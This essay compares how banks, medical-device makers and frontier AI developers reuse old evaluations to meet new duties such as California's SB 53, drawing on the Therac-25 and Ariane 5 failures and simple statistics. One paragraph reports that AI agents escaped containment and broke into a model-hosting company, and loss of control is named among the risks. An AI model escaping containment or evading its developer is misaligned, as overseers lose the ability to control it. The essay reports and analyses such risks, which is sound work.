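# Reusing existing evaluations to meet new safety obligations, and the risks this can leave unexamined

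## Tests, duties and the three fields compared

Organisations that make or use risky products usually test them well before any law requires it. When a law does impose duties, the cheapest way to respond is often to cite the tests already in use. Sometimes this is also the right response. Banks, medical device makers and AI companies have all done it, and regulators in all three fields have had to decide when to accept existing tests.

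California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to publish a framework of documented rules for identifying, testing and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded with a Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". It pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy that dates from 2023, and to its system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and risks that it publishes with new models.

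Nothing about this is improper, and the legislators expected it. They noted in the act (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)) that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, and they allowed companies to make the required disclosures in an ordinary system card. American bank regulators had taken a similar view in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), where the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that many banks "may already have in place a large portion of these practices".

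Still, an old, careful and honestly described practice can fail to address a new obligation. One part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk concerns a model that, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A test of how much a model helps a human hacker provides evidence about cyberattacks, but not about what the model would do unsupervised or about extortion. Anthropic's work on sabotage and loss of control may well fill these gaps, but that depends on what those tests measure, which a list of risk headings doesn't show.

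### The terms

An *evaluation* is any test, measurement, monitoring process or review that produces evidence about how a system behaves. An *obligation* is a duty to show or do something about safety, imposed by a law, a regulator or a code an organisation has signed. Problems can arise when someone uses an existing evaluation to meet a new obligation, which can be done well or badly.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a statistical model and has tested for years how well the scores predict who repays. The EU's AI Act now applies to the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the "high-risk" uses of AI, those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank could cite its repayment test as evidence of accuracy, explain why the people in the test resemble the people it scores today, and run a new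 test of whether the model unfairly turns some applicants away. Citing the repayment test this way is *reuse*, which means using an evaluation made for one purpose as evidence for another, with reasons why it still applies. If the bank instead listed the repayment test under "fundamental rights" with no explanation, that would be *relabelling*, which means presenting an existing evaluation as meeting a new obligation without showing that it applies. If nothing else in the bank's file examined unfair refusals, the file would also have a *coverage gap*, which is a risk that the obligation exists to address and that none of the cited evaluations examines.

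Relabelling and coverage gaps often occur together, but they are separate faults. A relabelled test might cover the new risk well, though nobody has shown that it does. A bank that reuses its evidence scrupulously might still leave a gap but record it, and a regulator can then act on it. Relabelling is the more worrying fault because it tends to produce gaps that no one has looked for.

Legislators have sometimes authorised reuse outright. The Food and Drug Administration's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States* lists as a milestone a 1997 act that permitted manufacturers to support a new version of a device with data from studies of earlier versions. Bank regulators come close to describing a method of reuse in which a bank keeps its earlier work and re-examines what has changed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which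 three agencies issued jointly in April 2026, advises a bank that extends a model beyond its original application to consider additional analysis of the new use and its limitations.

People who defend recycled tests usually argue that reuse avoids duplication. Duplication does waste money and staff time, but it doesn't hide any risk. The same bank regulators write that a bank's internal auditors would generally not repeat the work of the people who build and check its models, and should instead judge whether that work is rigorous. SB 53 also avoids duplication by letting California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then meet the state's requirements by following the federal rules. This requires a public body to compare the two sets of requirements before a developer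 can substitute one for the other, a step that relabelling an existing test omits.

Relabelling an old evaluation differs from false reporting, and rules against lying are probably a weak defence against it. A company lies if it invents a result or claims to follow a framework it ignores. A relabelled evaluation can contain no false statements, because the test took place and the score is correct, yet the reader has no reason to think the score bears on the new duty. SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and "misleading" might cover the worst cases. But the act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a compliance team that sincerely thought its old test was close enough would presumably invoke that exemption.

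Some harms fall outside the obligation altogether. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that developers must report under the act involve death, bodily injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The gap in this case was in the duty itself, not in a company's reuse of an old test, and the act's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called it a mistake.

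### Who tests, who checks, and against what harm

Banks use "model" in an older sense than AI companies do, to mean a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the value of a security or the chance that a borrower defaults. They call the testing, approval and monitoring of these methods model risk management. The developers test a model first. It is then validated, where possible by other people, to check that it is sound and fit for its use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people with enough standing to get the model changed. Internal auditors review the process and government examiners review the bank. The concern is mainly harm to the bank itself. In 2011 the agencies listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation, and in 2026 they narrowed the definition of model risk to "adverse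 financial consequences". The 2026 text excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on their own). For those, OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework in the autumn, called "Super Intelligence", and presented it as a supplement to existing practices. Examiners are not to treat the technology as a separate risk category.

With medical devices, the manufacturer tests and the FDA decides whether the product may go on sale. The harms at issue are injury to patients and treatment that does not work. Before 1976, according to a congressional report in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the agency had only limited authority, over devices that had already proved dangerous and injured people. Tarver (2026), in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, credits concern about the adverse effects of the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, with spurring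 the 1976 law, and describes Congress's goal as "a reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of medical devices". Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk. For the highest class, makers generally need premarket approval, with clinical evidence for the device itself. Most moderate-risk devices take a lighter route known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. That route relies on evidence about another product, so reuse is built into it. Most of the about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised also went through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

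AI companies mostly test their own frontier models, sometimes with outside evaluators. They test mainly for catastrophic misuse, such as expert help in making a biological weapon, and loss of control, where a model evades its developer or user. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it is a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, by default every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

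Deciding who checks is harder for AI than for the other two fields. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that companies in California design and run their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government gains the power to verify their claims. Verification is still limited. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) counted two newer state laws on AI auditors as of mid-November 2026. One creates a voluntary tier of government-credentialed auditors and the other a register of people who conduct audits, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a report on each of their riskiest models to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for such models, before release.

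The same weak argument would therefore meet different readers in each field. A device maker that relies on an ill-fitting old study must convince an FDA reviewer before the product reaches patients. In a bank, the first sceptical reader is a colleague, and the bank itself stands to lose money if that colleague doesn't challenge the argument. That incentive doesn't always work, because, as the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out in 2011, people who use a model seldom challenge a result that favours them. A frontier developer in California publishes its account before or at release, and no official has to approve it first. The losses from a catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company. Device makers and banks have had decades longer to practise relabelling, but in principle it should be easiest in the AI field.

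### The rules by date

- **1976:** the US Medical Device Amendments sort devices by risk and create the main routes to market.
- **April 2011:** US bank regulators publish guidance on developing, validating and governing models.
- **July 2024:** the EU publishes the AI Act, with duties that rise with the risk of the system.
- **July 2025:** the EU's Code of Practice gives makers of general-purpose AI models a way to meet their part of the Act.
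- **January 2026:** California's SB 53 takes effect for developers of frontier models.
- **April 2026:** US bank regulators replace the 2011 guidance and leave out generative and agentic AI.

The device law, the AI Act and SB 53 are statutes, while the Code of Practice is voluntary. Much of the AI Act does not yet apply. The EU amended it in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is built into an already regulated product, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records. The artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance by means other than the Code, and that the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules only in August 2026. Signing the Code does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. Under the Act, only harmonised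 standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

The bank guidance is weaker still. The OCC states in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new text sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking, but otherwise a bank can relabel a test under the guidance without breaking any rule.

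## When an old test result supports a new claim

Reuse and relabelling can start from the same file of old results. What separates them is whether anyone can say why the results still apply, and the reasons an organisation needs are much the same for a loan model, a scanner or a chatbot. Anyone who cites an old result in support of a new claim relies on five premises:

1. The original result was sound.
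2. The system is the same in the respects that matter.
3. The conditions of use are the same.
4. The test measured the quantity that the duty concerns.
5. The result is precise enough for the new threshold.

If one of these is false, the old result can still be true and carefully documented, but it doesn't support the new claim as stated.

The habit of spelling out such premises comes from educational testing. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature covered how to collect evidence much more fully than which evidence a particular case required. He proposed starting from the conclusion someone wants to draw from a score and using the details of that conclusion to decide what evidence is needed. The psychologist Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is "not a property of the test" but of what people take its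 scores to mean. He applied this to any method of documenting consistent behaviour, in objects and institutions as well as people, which includes safety evaluations. When a compliance officer calls a test "validated", the reader still needs to know for which conclusion.

Messick found Kane's method helpful but worried that an argument could leave out an assumption. Kane had illustrated the method with a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and examined seven assumptions behind it. None concerned the total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. People who apply the five premises carelessly could miss something similar. For example, a safety score averaged over ten hazards can be high even if the system fails every time on one of them.

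People also have a reason not to write their premises down. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) studied when a finding from one population holds in another. They observed that researchers who list threats to a finding look prudent, while those who state the assumptions that would justify it attract criticism. Researchers therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The temptation to leave assumptions unstated is presumably stronger in a compliance file, where a regulator can ask about every premise the company states.

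### The original result

Old results gain authority as people repeat them, often having seen only the headline number. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an example. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of hospital users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Hours of use are some evidence, but they reveal only the faults that operators happen to trigger and recognise.

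A more harmful estimate followed an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the position of a turntable inside the machine, redesigned that part, and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL told the FDA in its final report that it could not be sure of the cause. That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned. The hospital had taken an estimate about one suspected fault as evidence about the whole machine.

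An organisation can answer this kind of objection by producing the original protocol and the complete results, including anything it excluded, and having someone with no stake in the first test repeat part of it. AECL couldn't have produced those records. It told the FDA that "no single test plan and report exists for the software". Where records are missing, running the test again is probably less work than defending the old result.

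### The parts around the component

The best-known lesson of the Therac-25 is that a system may no longer be the same even if a component is unchanged, because the parts that kept that component safe can be removed.

Before the Therac-25, AECL and a French company, CGR, built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding a computer to accelerators that could already run without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which block the beam when something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL adapted the Therac-6 software and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, but decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks and used software checks for many of their functions instead.

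The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a metal target and a filter absorbed much of the energy before it reached the patient. The turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake, and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. One part of the program did not register an edit made entirely within that time, but another part did and moved the turntable. The machine could then use X-ray beam settings with the turntable in position for electrons. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. A second Tyler patient, overdosed in April after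 the same kind of edit, died within three weeks.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same fault in his Therac-20. He had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then stopped for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences set off the same bug. On the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance, because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

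The Therac-20's clean record was evidence about its software and circuits together. AECL kept the software but dropped some of the hardware protection, so the premise that the system was the same in the respects that mattered no longer held. The original result was still sound for the Therac-20, although one could argue otherwise because the code already contained the bug. The bug injured patients only after AECL changed the hardware. Leveson and Turner conclude more generally that only a whole system can be called safe, not software by itself.

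It is less clear how far AECL consciously relied on the old record. Its March 1983 safety analysis gave past experience a good deal of weight by excluding software errors on the assumption that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. But the quality assurance manager apparently didn't know until after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. A company can't check whether a component still has its old protections if it doesn't know where the component came from.

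Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, attributes the Therac-25 deaths directly to software that the maker, AECL, carried over without fully checking for incompatibilities. This fits the Tyler accidents but oversimplifies the series as a whole. The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different coding flaw, and Leveson and Turner could not establish which software errors caused the three accidents of 1985. They also blame AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries and its overconfidence in its risk assessments.

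To meet the objection, the organisation needs to list everything that has changed, including whatever surrounds the component it kept, and either explain why each change doesn't matter or run a new test. It should also ask what would prevent harm if an inherited component failed. The Therac-20 had a circuit to do this, while the Therac-25 relied largely on more software. The organisation should compare the current version with the one that someone actually tested, since small differences can add up over successive versions, a recurring problem with medical devices. Before the Therac-25 went on sale, the FDA had asked AECL only to show substantial equivalence.

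### A different mix of cases

A system can stay the same in every part and still perform worse because it meets different cases. Pearl and Bareinboim start with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of some treatment in each age group. Someone then wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the answer is

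P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z.

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group, and "do(x)" means that the experimenters assigned the treatment. The asterisk marks New York. The formula multiplies the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products.

The formula concerns the effects of treatments, but Pearl and Bareinboim point out that it looks like standardisation, which demographers have used for a century, and the same arithmetic works for a test score. Suppose a tool detects 95% of the cases of a disease in group A and 70% in group B. The original test drew 90% of its cases from A and 10% from B, so the overall detection rate was

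0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

In a new population where the cases divide equally, the rate would be

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

The tool hasn't changed, but it now misses 17.5% of cases, up from 7.5%. If the new duty required 90% detection, the tool would comply only where group B made up at most a fifth of cases. These shares are based on people who have the disease, and may differ from the shares among everyone the tool screens.

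The calculation is trivial, so it is hard to excuse a company that reports 92.5% to a regulator responsible for the second population when it could report 82.5% from the same data. But many overall scores come without results by group, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation.

The formula requires the rate within each group to be the same in the new population as in the old one, though the mix of groups may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim vary their example to show how this assumption can fail. Suppose the researchers didn't record age and used language proficiency as a stand-in. If New Yorkers acquire their language skills at a younger age, a New Yorker with a given level of skill may be in quite a different age group from someone in Los Angeles with the same skill. Since age affects the response to treatment and language doesn't, reweighting by language skill gives the wrong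 answer.

The detection tool could fail in the same way. Suppose it looks for tumours, and group A's scans come from new machines and group B's from old ones, but the machine's age makes no difference to detection. The tool finds every large tumour and half of the small ones. In the original test, 90% of group A's tumours were large but only 40% of group B's were, which produces the 95% and 70% rates above. In a region where only 40% of tumours are large, whichever machine a clinic owns, the tool will detect 70% of all tumours. With an even split between old and new machines, the formula still gives 82.5%.

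More data from the original test would not necessarily reveal the mistake. If that test recorded the machine but not the size of the tumour, its results would fit both explanations equally well. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that justifying a transfer depends on knowing what causes the difference between the populations. In their diagrams, researchers must mark every mechanism that might differ, and if they have to mark all the mechanisms, they have no basis for transferring anything.

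An organisation that wants to defend the premise about conditions can therefore either explain why the groups it used capture whatever drives performance, or collect a modest sample from the new population and check the rate within each group. The second is usually more convincing, and it is much cheaper than a full new trial, so an organisation that declines to do it should say why.

### Conditions outside the old test: Ariane 5

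Reweighting also requires that every kind of case in the new population appeared in the old test. If one is missing, there is no old rate to multiply by its new share. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of a case that earlier tests had not covered.

Ariane 5 carried two guidance units that measured its position and movement. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units' design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software. One function aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a brief late halt in the countdown wouldn't force the launch team to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it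 so that the two rockets would share software.

The function calculated a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the number exceeded that limit. The software treated this as a fault and shut the unit down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket broke up and exploded.

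An earlier analysis had found seven variables that could cause such an error, and the programmers protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed the values were either physically limited or far below the maximum. That was true on Ariane 4's trajectory. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

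With the Therac-25, the surrounding hardware had changed. The unit on Ariane 5 was practically identical to the one on Ariane 4, but its reuse rested on the false premise that the conditions of use were the same. A long record of successful Ariane 4 flights could not have made up for this, because the number could not get near the limit on those flights. The engineers rigorously tested the unit against environmental factors, beyond what they expected on Ariane 5, but they never ran it through the new rocket's countdown and flight path.

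The Board's recommendations are a good procedure for defending this premise. The Board wanted to require suppliers to state the limits within which each mission-critical device works. Engineers who reuse the equipment should then identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it will receive, and check those assumptions against the stated limits. The Board also wanted reviewers from outside the project to take part, and to consider "the substance of arguments" instead of checking that verifications had taken place. A compliance reviewer who confirms only that a cited test exists makes the mistake the Board warned against.

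### A different quantity

Messick's work is the most useful for the premise about what the test measured. He describes two ways a score can misrepresent what it is supposed to measure. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it should cover. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something else also affects the score. A mathematics exam with long written questions partly measures reading, so poor readers who know the mathematics get lower scores than they should. This kind of error can also make scores too high, as when a reading test uses a passage that some candidates already know well.

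Both faults matter in safety evaluations. A new duty can create the first without any change to the test, as SB 53 did for tests of how much a model helps human hackers. When an AI developer reuses an old test whose questions have been public for years, the result may make a new model look better than it is, because the model may have seen the questions in training.

The bank's repayment test is a clearer case because the new duty concerns unfair refusals. The test provides no evidence for the substantial claim, which a bank might make, that accurate predictions are fair, though they may be under some definitions of fairness. It has no repayment data for the people the bank rejected, because they never got a loan.

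Defenders of an old test often say that it measures a good proxy. Medical researchers have long used quick measurements as proxies for outcomes that take years to appear. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, cholesterol stands in for heart disease. Once a trial has shown that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and the population then differs from the one in the trial. The drug in the original trial may also affect the heart in ways that don't involve cholesterol. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for this case, but it requires cholesterol data from the new population and assumes that the change comes only from how people respond to the drug. If some unrecorded factor has also changed, the formula no longer holds.

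Proxies for safety probably face the same pressure. A developer that knows regulators will look at a particular score has a reason to improve the score directly, which may weaken the link between the score and actual harm.

Messick answers the objection by saying that general evidence for a test may need support from specific evidence that the test is relevant to the new purpose. For a safety duty, this could come from a study, even a small one, comparing the old score with a direct measurement of the new harm. Without such a study, this premise is the hardest of the five to repair. An organisation can reweight its results if the mix of cases has changed and run more trials if it lacks precision, but a larger repayment test would still measure only repayment.

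### How many clean trials are enough

New duties sometimes bring stricter limits, and a result that comfortably met the old limit may be too imprecise to show that the new one is met. This is clearest when a test has found no failures.

Suppose a system fails in any one trial with probability *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

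(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For 300 trials the solution is *p* ≈ 0.00994, so the true failure rate could be almost 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives about the same answer. If a new rule allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses, the same equation gives 29,956 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to roughly 47,000.

A test of 300 trials can hardly distinguish a system exactly at a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses from one that fails ten times as often. The system at the limit would get through the trials without a failure about 97% of the time, and the worse system would do so about 74% of the time. An organisation with 300 clean trials may still be tempted to tell a regulator that its system has "never failed in testing".

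These figures also assume that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If the 300 trials consist of 10 scenarios reworded 30 times each, and the wording makes no difference, they provide about as much information as 10 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 26%. Ariane 5 had a second guidance unit in case the first failed. This protected against random hardware faults, but both units ran identical software, so a software error would make them fail together.

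The cancer centre in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident there. If each patient counts as one independent trial, that record bounds the rate of serious accidents at about 0.6% per patient, and a radiation machine needs a much lower bound to be considered safe. The patients were also not equivalent trials, because the bug appeared only when an operator edited the prescription quickly, and the Tyler operator had become faster with practice. Her early patients therefore provided less evidence about the later ones than the same number of equivalent trials would have.

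AECL's safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. If that meant one in 100 billion treatments, supporting it by testing alone would take about 300 billion trials without that error. Engineers can sometimes defend very small probabilities by combining the failure rates of separate parts, provided that the parts fail independently and nobody counts the same evidence twice. But Leveson and Turner point out that such analyses leave out whatever is hard to quantify, which in this case was the software.

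Reweighting makes the precision problem worse. If the detection test above used 1,000 cases, only 100 came from group B. The original figure of 92.5% then has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The reweighted figure of 82.5% has a margin of about 4.5 points, because those 100 cases now determine half of it. A company that reweights an old result should also recalculate the margin.

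The company can run more trials, but they may cost too much. It can also make a weaker claim, telling the regulator that it has shown the failure rate is below 1% but hasn't shown that it is below one in 10,000. Or it can add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the component, like the Therac-20's circuits, so that the component no longer has to meet the stricter limit alone.

Too much concern for precision can also do harm. Ariane 5's engineers originally planned to include the real guidance units in their simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because the electronics that fed test signals to the real units weren't accurate enough, and partly because the units had already passed their own tests. The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but thought it "clearly better to compromise on accuracy" and test the real equipment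 in the complete system. It found that such a test could have detected the failure before the flight.

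## Approval by comparison with an earlier product: medical devices

The engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance unit in Ariane 5 judged for themselves whether the unit's record still applied, but for medical devices in the United States, a regulator makes that judgement. Under the 510(k) route, a company compares its new product with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The company must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the product, and it can't sell it until the agency finds the two devices substantially equivalent.

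Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States come through the FDA's 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an earlier one. Kim, working from an earlier version of the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, found that 1,195 of 1,247 had come through 510(k). The list had grown to 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). MedTech Dive put the number authorised in 2025 at 331, the most in any year.

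### The questions a reviewer answers

The procedure appears in the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), guidance for companies and the agency's own staff. A reviewer works through six questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics?
4. If they differ, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
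5. Are the maker's methods for testing the differences acceptable?
6. Do the data show that the devices are equivalent?

A device cannot rely on comparison with an earlier product if it has a new intended use or a difference that raises new questions. It then falls into the highest risk class by default. Its maker can seek premarket approval or, if the risk is low or moderate, request a "De Novo" classification, the route for new kinds of device. If the only problem is weak data, the maker can gather more and apply again.

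A predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved to a lower risk class, or one that was itself cleared through 510(k). A device can no longer serve as a predicate if the FDA removed it from the market on its own initiative or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. A manufacturer's voluntary recall does not disqualify a device, which helps explain Kim's complaint that the FDA accepts predicates already shown to be unsafe or ineffective.

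"Same intended use" is also a fairly broad category. A bone plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and one for fractures at its ends have the same intended use, because both hold long bones together. A change in the patients or the disease counts as a new intended use only if it may affect safety or effectiveness in a way that the comparison can't evaluate. But a company can't rely on one predicate for its intended use and another, with a different intended use, for its technology, which the FDA calls using a "split predicate".

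The guidance illustrates the questions with a knee implant that has a new coating, X. The predicate is a knee implant with coating A. Both replace a knee, but the coatings differ chemically, so their technology differs. The reviewer asks what could go wrong with a coating. It might harm tissue or stop the implant from fixing firmly to the bone. Both concerns also apply to coating A, so coating X raises no different questions, and the maker goes on to testing.

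Here the maker may point to a hip implant that already uses coating X. The hip implant can't serve as the predicate, but the maker can reuse the methods that characterised its coating if it gives a scientific rationale. In the example, the rationale holds because the length of contact with the body and the mechanical tests are relevant to both joints. The FDA adds that the same argument might fail for a coating from a cardiovascular implant. The maker's reasons for reusing the methods are specific enough that a reviewer could reject them.

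For features that the two devices share, a comparison of specifications and materials is usually enough. Where they differ in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness, the FDA expects more evidence as the differences grow, though the law lets it request only the minimum needed to decide. The agency also relies partly on its earlier conclusion that the predicate was safe and effective. Reviewers in the 510(k) process therefore examine whether the device and its use are the same much more closely than whether the earlier conclusion was sound. A predicate from before 1976 may have had no original FDA evaluation.

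### An AI product with a non-AI predicate

Suppose a company sells a program that sorts mammograms by breast density, using rules that its programmers wrote. A rival trains a neural network on labelled mammograms to do the same job and names the older program as its predicate. The predicate is on the market and the intended use is identical, but the technology differs, so approval depends on whether the network raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.

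Whether the network raises different questions from the older software depends on how broadly the reviewer words them. "How often does the program agree with expert radiologists?" applies to both products, and with that wording the rival can proceed to testing and get its network cleared by comparison with software that contains no AI. "Has the program learned to rely on something in the image other than breast tissue?" is a real concern for networks but hardly arises for rules that a person wrote and can read. Kim cites a study of AI that looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays and had learned such shortcuts. He finds it unclear what standard the FDA uses to decide that a question is different.

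Kim's example is WRDensity, a breast-density product from Whiterabbit.ai that the FDA cleared in 2020. He traced its predicates, and their predicates, back to 1991, as far as the FDA's records for this device go. The chain contains both AI and non-AI products.

Clearing a neural network by comparison with an older, rule-based program can reasonably be defended. If the network matches radiologists at least as well as the older program on a representative set of mammograms, the difference in method matters little to a patient. The older program then only sets the standard to meet, and the evidence comes from the new test. The defence fails if the reviewer treats the older program's record as evidence about the network, or if the test images are too uniform to expose a shortcut the network relies on.

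*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) measures how common these pairings are among the AI devices on the FDA's list that were authorised in 2024, using details extracted by hand from the public summary of each decision. Of 168 devices, 159 had come through 510(k), and 155 of those had an identifiable main predicate. The 155 devices shared 141 predicates, 91 of them AI-based and 50 not. Fourteen predicates served more than one device, and the totals match only if each of the 14 served exactly two. This means that 53 of the 155 devices, about a third, rested mainly on a predicate without AI.

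The total is probably too low because Almarie and colleagues consulted the list in May 2025, when it was out of date. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) notes that the FDA did not update it between September 2024 and July 2025. Kim counts 235 AI devices for 2024. The missing devices may or may not have similar predicates.

The same study found that 126 of the 155 devices relied on a single predicate. The FDA prefers this because one predicate makes for a cleaner comparison. Products with several predicates can be harder to judge. Kim gives the example of the DePuy ASR XL hip replacement, which had six immediate predicates that even together did not cover everything it did. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites metal-on-metal hips as a case where failing to appreciate the differences between successive devices had disastrous effects on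 patients.

More troubling, 137 of the study's 141 predicates had themselves come through 510(k), so almost every new device extended a chain of earlier comparisons.

### Why equivalence doesn't carry along a chain

No test can establish that two devices are exactly equally accurate, so in practice "equivalent" has to mean "not worse by more than some margin". Unlike with exact equality, a device can then be equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, while the first is worse than the third by more than the margin.

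Take an original device that detects 92% of cancers, and suppose that reviewers accept a successor if it is no more than 2 percentage points worse than its own predicate. The 2 points are an illustration, not an FDA rule. The worst sequence that passes every comparison is

92% → 90% → 88% → 86% → 84% → 82%.

After *n* generations the total loss can reach 2*n* points, or 10 points after five. Although every reviewer applied the rule correctly, the fifth-generation device misses 18 cancers in 100, while the original missed 8. The newer device would have failed by a wide margin if its maker had compared it with the original.

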